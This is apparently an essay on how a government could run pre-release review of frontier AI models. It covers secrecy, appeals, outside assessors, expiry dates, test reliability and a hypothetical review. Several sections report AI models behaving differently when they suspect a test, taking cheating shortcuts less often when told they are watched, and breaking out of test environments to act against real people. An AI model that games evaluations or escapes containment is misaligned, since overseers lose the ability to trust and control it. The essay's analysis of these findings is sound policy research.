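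Such additions tend to last, however. In 2018 the government temporarily banned a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2025. That may well have been the right decision, since fentanyl has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. But the example suggests that an expiry date will more reliably make legislators vote on an addition than remove it.

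### Publishing the rules without the tests

A limit on a reviewer's purpose is of little use if outsiders cannot see whether the reviewer keeps to it. Secrecy was the main complaint about the White House framework. In a letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked him to publish the framework. The groups ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the free-market right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and working details.

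Secrecy causes practical problems even for people who support the review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies officials hadn't briefed might not volunteer because they knew too little about the review. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. Officials could also use a secret benchmark and their say over trusted partners to favour particular companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) raised that risk in May in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, but thought it worth accepting given the threat of cyberattacks.

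The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions and detailed results, because publishing them could help developers game the tests and help attackers. It's much harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts or how a hospital can apply to be a trusted partner.

De Mooy points out that export control rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. A company selling encryption could look up the key length at which it needed a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because hacking skill, unlike key length, isn't a single number. A public description such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help" would leave room for argument, but most developers could still use it to work out whether they were anywhere near the threshold.

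A group of senators proposed a similar division in August. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days in an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They also wanted Congress to write a public framework into law. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the White House had still not published its version as of October 13.

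The executive order does much more to protect developers' secrets than to inform the public. The text in the Federal Register places conditions on access to a model, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It does not require officials to tell the public how many models they have examined.

### Reasons and appeals

Written reasons let a developer see whether the reviewer stopped a model over a danger on the list. De Mooy would limit the government to five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Each would need a written explanation tied to a published standard. The developer could then appeal to a different authority. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no such explanation when it used export controls against Fable 5.

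The courts once imposed rules of this kind on film censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cinemas submit films to a state board before showing them. The Court held that a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either approve a film or go to court, where the censor must prove that the film is unlawful and a judge must be able to make a quick final ruling. Maryland rewrote its law to include short deadlines, and its board kept reviewing films until 1981, so strict procedure evidently did not prevent the review from working.

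This precedent may matter for AI because Mark and Scher classify restrictions on releasing open models or selling online access to a model as a "prior restraint", the legal term for stopping speech in advance. Courts haven't settled whether releasing a frontier model counts as speech. A court would also need far longer to judge a model than to watch a film. A judge would therefore probably have to rely on the government's experts for the technical facts and ask mainly whether the reviewer had followed the law.

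If only developers can appeal the reviewer's decisions, they will challenge delays but never approvals that were too generous. NEPA lets a project's opponents sue too, but those lawsuits cause the delays that the *Seven County* majority criticized. An outside check on the reviewer's technical work may be a better way to catch lax approvals.

### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes such a check for the executive order's cyber tests. Nobody independent is currently in a position to catch an error in them. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, would assess the tests. Government officials with security clearances would keep the final decision. After consulting the security agencies, NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and these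 criteria would be based on what an organisation does.

Federally funded research and development centres are private or university-run bodies that work closely with a government sponsor. The Congressional Research Service counted 42 of them, sponsored by 12 federal agencies, in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The Federation admits that adding another assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable.

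The proposal's weak point is independence from the government. The Defense Department sponsors the centres the proposal relies on, and the NSA is part of that department. An engineer at one of these centres could readily tell the NSA that a test was badly designed, but would find it harder to report that officials had used the test to punish a company. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* also suggests a new laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department, which would at least not answer to the Defense Department.

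Rules about independence also need someone to enforce them. The case study of ethics boards quoted earlier cites a survey of 893 board members, 36% of whom had some tie to industry in the previous year. They told their boards about only two-thirds of those ties, and nearly a third of the members reporting conflicts took part in the reviews anyway.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes legislators re-examine a review system and gives the reviewer a reason to keep good records. The five-year renewals of the FDA's fee law have worked fairly well in this respect. De Mooy suggests tying expiry to reporting, so that the review system would return to Congress if the AI reviewer kept failing to publish its figures.

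An expiry date may end a useful programme by accident. The Homeland Security Department used to check whether high-risk chemical plants were protected against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the department's authority expired. A law could reduce this risk by setting an expiry date only for the power to delay models, so that testing and reporting would continue.

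### Bagley's warning about procedure

Most of these proposals would add procedure, and procedure is what made environmental review slow. In "The Procedure Fetish", a 2019 article in the *Michigan Law Review*, University of Michigan law professor Nicholas Bagley wrote that American lawyers tend to assume more procedure makes agencies more legitimate and harder for industry to capture. He thinks both assumptions are weak, because the public also judges a government by whether it acts promptly and competently, and because well-funded companies can use every extra comment period or lawsuit better than ordinary citizens can. Added procedure may therefore increase industry's influence over agencies instead of limiting it.

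Bagley wants people who propose a new procedural step to show that it is worth the delay, instead of treating it as harmless. He doesn't want to abolish procedure. The *Seven County* majority similarly said that, under NEPA, intrusive judges had led nervous agencies to write longer and longer studies.

The evidence that procedure generally slows government down is mixed. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied decades of Interior Department rules and found only weak evidence that procedural requirements had seriously hindered rulemaking. The department had issued many rules, most of them fairly quickly. The data couldn't include rules that officials never attempted because the process looked too hard, so the study doesn't refute Bagley. But it does suggest that NEPA may be an unusually bad case.

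Another objection is that informal power has its own drawbacks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call the White House's methods "presidential regulation" and consider them less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Bagley was mainly concerned with agencies that struggle to act at all, but the AI reviewers of 2026 acted within hours, and the people affected couldn't find out which rules applied. His warning seems to me a good reason to choose procedures carefully rather than to have none.

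### Which checks are cheap?

A check adds little delay if officials can do the work before a model arrives or after it has gone. It can add a lot if every release has to wait for it. The delays below are judgements, since nobody has measured them for AI:

| Check | Likely delay per model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None; they may save time | Some developers will aim just below the line |
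| Short written reasons | A day or so | They grow longer if courts pick them apart |
| Appeal by the developer | None unless the reviewer holds the model back | Nobody appeals a lax approval |
| Outsiders can sue while the release waits | Months or years | Opponents can use delay as a weapon |
| Assessor who works alongside the testers | A few days | More people have access to secret models |
| Assessor who starts after the testers finish | Weeks | The two reviews may repeat each other |
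| Yearly figures on reviews and waiting times | None | The reviewer may choose a flattering start date |
| Expiry date | None | The programme may lapse by accident |

Publishing review criteria probably brings the most benefit for the effort. In Stern's study of medical devices, approvals got faster once the FDA had issued objective guidelines for a type of device. The criteria take work to write, but officials need to agree on them privately anyway to treat two companies alike.

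How much appeals delay releases depends largely on who may bring them. Suppose officials review 20 models a year, approve 18 and hold back 2, and each appeal takes 10 days. If only the developers of the 2 held models can appeal, appeals add at most 20 days, an average of one day per model. If outsiders can also challenge approvals before release, and do so for half of the 18 approved models, the total rises to 110 days, or 5.5 per model. Letting outsiders complain only after release, while the model stays available, would bring the average back to one day. That would be reasonable for a model its developer can withdraw, but too late for one whose weights anyone can download.

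## Do these lessons carry over to frontier AI?

A company can take a closed model offline within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't undo what people have already done with the model. The older review systems mostly dealt with harm that built up over time. Merck sold Vioxx for five years, which was far too long, but withdrawing it still protected everyone who would have taken it later. If a model helped someone release a contagious pathogen, withdrawing the model wouldn't stop the pathogen from spreading.

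There is reason for more caution with frontier AI than the FDA's record alone would justify. A reviewer can clear a wrongly delayed model a month later, but may be unable to undo the harm from approving a dangerous one.

The argument is weaker for harms that people can repair. Most companies recover from being hacked, though an attack on a power grid or a hospital can kill people. So irreversibility matters most for biological weapons and models that escape control, and less for ordinary hacking, which is the executive order's main concern.

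### How much a month costs

Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. A 30-day review would use up 40% of a 75-day lead over the next model. By contrast, for a drug that then sells under patent for 12 years, a ten-month review equals about 7% of that period.

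That comparison exaggerates the loss, however. If every model arrives 30 days late, each still has 75 days as the newest product because its successor is late too. The developer collects its revenue a month later, and users are always a month behind where they would have been. That is a real loss, but much smaller than 40% of each model's value.

Review delays do much more harm when they affect one company and not its competitors, or when nobody knows how long they will last. A predictable 30-day wait is therefore less harmful than an unpredictable one that averages 30 days, which makes a fixed review deadline more valuable for AI than it was for drugs.

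Frequent releases also make it harder to define what is under review. Ball expects that developers may one day update a model's weights weekly or even continuously, with a different version for each user. Nobody could review each update for 30 days. The law would have to specify how big a change requires a new review. The 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on the manufacturer to describe its changes.

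### Competitors and open models

An unreviewed AI model can roughly match a held-back one within months, which doesn't usually happen with drugs the FDA holds back. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months. The UK's AISI found that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

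Holding back a model therefore mostly delays public access to its capabilities. If the model has a 93-day lead, a 30-day review ends about two months before an open model catches up. A 300-day review would keep a closed model and its safeguards off the market for about 200 days after anyone could download an equally capable open one.

Closed models' real lead over open ones may be longer than 93 days. Raschka's figure compares overall scores, which can hide a larger gap in one dangerous skill. It also counts from a closed model's release, and some open developers rely on distilling released models. Those developers would probably take longer to match a model that a reviewer held back.

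### Models that stay inside the company

A review required only at release would not cover some of the models that worry people most. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work but that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The gap between internal and public models has since become a larger issue. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of these unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.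 Unreleased models had also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Drugs are a poor guide here because an experimental compound in a freezer can't hurt anyone, and the FDA can object before the first volunteer takes it. An AI model, by contrast, can break into someone else's computer while its developer is still testing it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Slow pre-deployment review might even make this problem worse by giving companies another reason to use their best models only internally.

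Release still adds a danger, because it lets millions of people use the model, and some of them may misuse it maliciously. Review before release can address that danger, but embedded evaluators or company audits are better suited to dangers that arise inside the company.

### Can the tests support a decision?

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes about half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

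METR needed harder tasks because the best models were completing nearly all the old ones. In March, Cotra, who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required review at 24 hours, nobody could have said with much confidence whether that model needed review.

A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress at METR's doubling rate. So testers can have a good estimate of how fast AI is improving without knowing whether a particular model has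 crossed a threshold.

Time horizons measure the ability to do useful work, not danger, but tests of dangerous abilities also run out of hard tasks, and the most relevant skills can be the hardest to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result is mildly reassuring about how soon AI will run AI research by itself, but it also shows that people still have to judge some results one at a time, which is slow.

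The uncertainty remains even with close access to the company. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic and reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's interpretation.

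### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may act differently because it is being tested. In a British government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models, as Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

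A model might behave well only while someone is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some early evidence of this. In a scenario that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

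OpenAI researchers found an effect in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference by itself, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

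A reviewer can't correct for this by assuming that real behaviour is always a bit worse than test behaviour. The problem is probably smaller for a narrow gate that tests only whether a model can hack, since a model that succeeds has shown that it can, but a failure is harder to interpret. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations says reports should explain how the evaluators checked for refusals, which can hide what a model can do, and for shortcuts that earn credit without showing the skill.

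Developers can supplement tests with other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which people try to make the model misbehave. An outside reviewer who gets a finished model for 30 days can do some of this but depends on the developer for records of how the model behaved over months of internal use.

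### How weak tests cause both kinds of error

Suppose one in ten models a reviewer sees is dangerous. A weak test passes 30% of dangerous models and fails 30% of safe ones, while for a strong test both rates are 5%. The reviewer wants each approved model to have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

| Invented case | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass once | 30% | 5% |
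| Chance that a model that passed once is dangerous | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Passes in a row needed to get below 1% | 3 | 1 |
| Safe models that fail at least one of those tests | 66% | 5% |

If a deadline forces a decision after one weak test, nearly a third of the dangerous models will pass review. Without a deadline, a careful reviewer will ask for a second test and then a third, and two-thirds of the safe models will fail at least one of them. Each failure then becomes a reason for another test. This can happen even if the reviewer is neither timid nor incompetent.

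Repeating the test may not help. The figures for three weak tests depend on their errors being unrelated. If a model passes because it recognises the test, it will probably recognise the next one too, and the reviewer will become more confident without learning anything.

Unclear evidence can delay a release even when no government is involved. In August, OpenAI slowed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, OpenAI said the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold. It still planned to release Astra broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

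### Who does the testing

Better tests need specialists, and the American centre, CAISI, has had trouble keeping and using them. Ball wrote in June that most of its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring's crisis over Mythos-level models, and couldn't talk to other agencies. He added that nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. The centre's budget also limits hiring. If one specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the whole $10 million would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing.

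The British institute has about eight times the money, but it still had to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one test used their internet access to act against real people. It reported the incident in August. It also tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It couldn't resume most of its testing until around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some evaluations over the summer, after their models broke out of test environments and into real systems (Fortune (2026)).

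If Britain had begun a 30-day review on September 1, the most important tests would have barely started by the deadline. The FDA and the Army Corps of Engineers have also had staff shortages, but neither has to worry that a routine test will lead to an attack on someone uninvolved. A deadline for AI review therefore needs to specify what happens if testers can't safely run a test in time.

### When is a wait worth it?

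Let *p* be the chance that review averts a catastrophe, *L* the loss the catastrophe would cause, *c* the cost of each day of delay and *T* the number of days. Review is worth its delay if

*p* × *L* > *c* × *T*.

Suppose delay costs $50 million a day and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A 30-day review costs $1.5 billion, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.15%. A 300-day review costs $15 billion and is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1.5%.

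These percentages are easier to judge over many models. If officials review 20 models a year, the 30-day review breaks even if it prevents one trillion-dollar catastrophe about every 33 years. The 300-day review would have to prevent one about every three years, which is much harder to believe.

Breaking *p* into parts also shows why the quality of the tests matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model would lead to a catastrophe if released, the tests catch half of such models, and holding one back prevents the catastrophe only 30% of the time, because in the other cases an open model soon makes it possible anyway. Multiplying these gives 0.15%, exactly the break-even point for a 30-day review. If the tests caught only a quarter of dangerous models, the benefit of the same review would no longer justify the delay. Improving the tests can therefore make a review worthwhile when extending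 it would not.

The rule can mislead if people apply it only to the whole review. Suppose that 30 days of testing gives a *p* of 1%, and 300 days raises it to 1.6%. The long review passes, since 1.6% is above 1.5%. But the short one is worth $10 billion and costs $1.5 billion, for a net gain of $8.5 billion, while the long one has a net gain of only $1 billion. The last 270 days cost $13.5 billion and add $6 billion in safety benefits. A reviewer asking for more time should have to show what the extra days will add.

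The formula leaves out a good deal:

- **Lives.** If a catastrophe killed a million people, and each life counted as $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion and the 30-day threshold would fall to 0.015%. If the loss were human extinction, almost any delay would pass, and the formula would stop being useful for choosing between a month and a year.
- **Changing costs.** A day of delay costs most when defenders urgently need the model, and very little once a better one has replaced it.
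- **Harm from waiting.** If defenders go without the model, delay may itself make a catastrophe more likely, and *p* should be lower to reflect this.
- **Who pays.** The developer and its customers bear most of the cost of delay, while a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

Nobody can estimate *p* to within a tenth of a percentage point, and honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten or more. The formula is most useful for showing what someone has to believe to support a given delay.

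### A hypothetical review

A hypothetical law lists three dangers: large-scale hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and escape from the developer's control. A developer must submit a model for review if, in the developer's own tests, it breaks into a well-defended practice network in at least one attempt in five. A company finds that its new closed model, Juniper, succeeds in three attempts out of ten.

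Some people would object before the review begins. *Out of Control* would make submission voluntary. Ball would point out that the company has already used Juniper internally for three months, and would rather have auditors examine that use. Hinton would object to the short list because he wants the company to show that its product is safe, not just that it avoids three particular disasters.

On day 0 the company hands over Juniper with its final safeguards and the results of the company's own tests. The reviewer confirms in writing that the file is complete, which starts a 30-day clock. By day 12 the testers have confirmed that Juniper is very good at hacking and that its safeguards block nearly all their attempts to misuse it, so they close that part of the review.

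The biology results are less clear. In a small trial, people without laboratory training score 9 points higher on a planning task with Juniper than with an ordinary internet search, but the margin of error is 12 points either way. In several transcripts, the model's output includes a guess that it is being tested. The *Just Security* article predicted this kind of dispute over biology tests.

On day 28 the reviewer uses the one 15-day extension the law allows. To get it, the reviewer has to name the danger, the missing evidence and the test that could settle the question, so it can't just ask for more data. Critics of approval gates would expect reviewers to use the extension almost every time, and developers would probably plan for 45 days from the start. Someone more worried about catastrophe would reply that 15 days is far too short for a good biology trial.

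The second, larger trial finds a gain of 5 points, with a margin of error of 6, so Juniper might give no help or quite a lot. Time runs out on day 45, and the law's default rule then determines what happens.

Under a default of release, the company may launch Juniper on day 46 unless the reviewer issues a written finding that it is too dangerous, which these results hardly support. Under a default of waiting, the company can't launch until the reviewer approves Juniper, and these results don't clearly support approval either. Hinton's approach implies the second default, because it puts the burden of proof on the company. *Out of Control* would strongly favor the first, if there had to be a gate at all.

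Suppose the reviewer instead finds enough evidence to limit Juniper's advanced biology features to vetted laboratories. The company appeals to a panel outside the agency, and the panel has 10 days to decide whether the finding fits the listed danger and the published standard. Londoño would want at least this much protection. If the company waits for the panel before launching, the whole process takes 55 days. At $50 million a day, the delay costs $2.75 billion, so the break-even *p* rises to 0.275%.

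### How much the default decides

The default makes little difference to a model with clear test results, because the reviewer can approve it or stop it in time. Suppose that a reviewer with enough staff sees 20 models in a year:

| Test results (invented) | Models | If the default is release | If the default is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly acceptable | 14 | Released | Released |
| Clearly dangerous | 2 | Held back | Held back |
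| Still unclear at the deadline | 4, of which 1 is dangerous | All released, including the dangerous one | All held back, including 3 safe ones |

Both rules treat 16 of the 20 models the same way. If the tests got worse and 10 results were unclear, the default would decide half of the cases. So people who argue over the default are partly arguing about how good the tests will be.

The default can differ between closed and open models. Release is a more reasonable default for closed models, because the developer can withdraw one later and may be able to limit the disputed ability to trusted users in the meantime, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra. The case for waiting is much stronger for open weights, though it weakens if an equally capable open model is already available.
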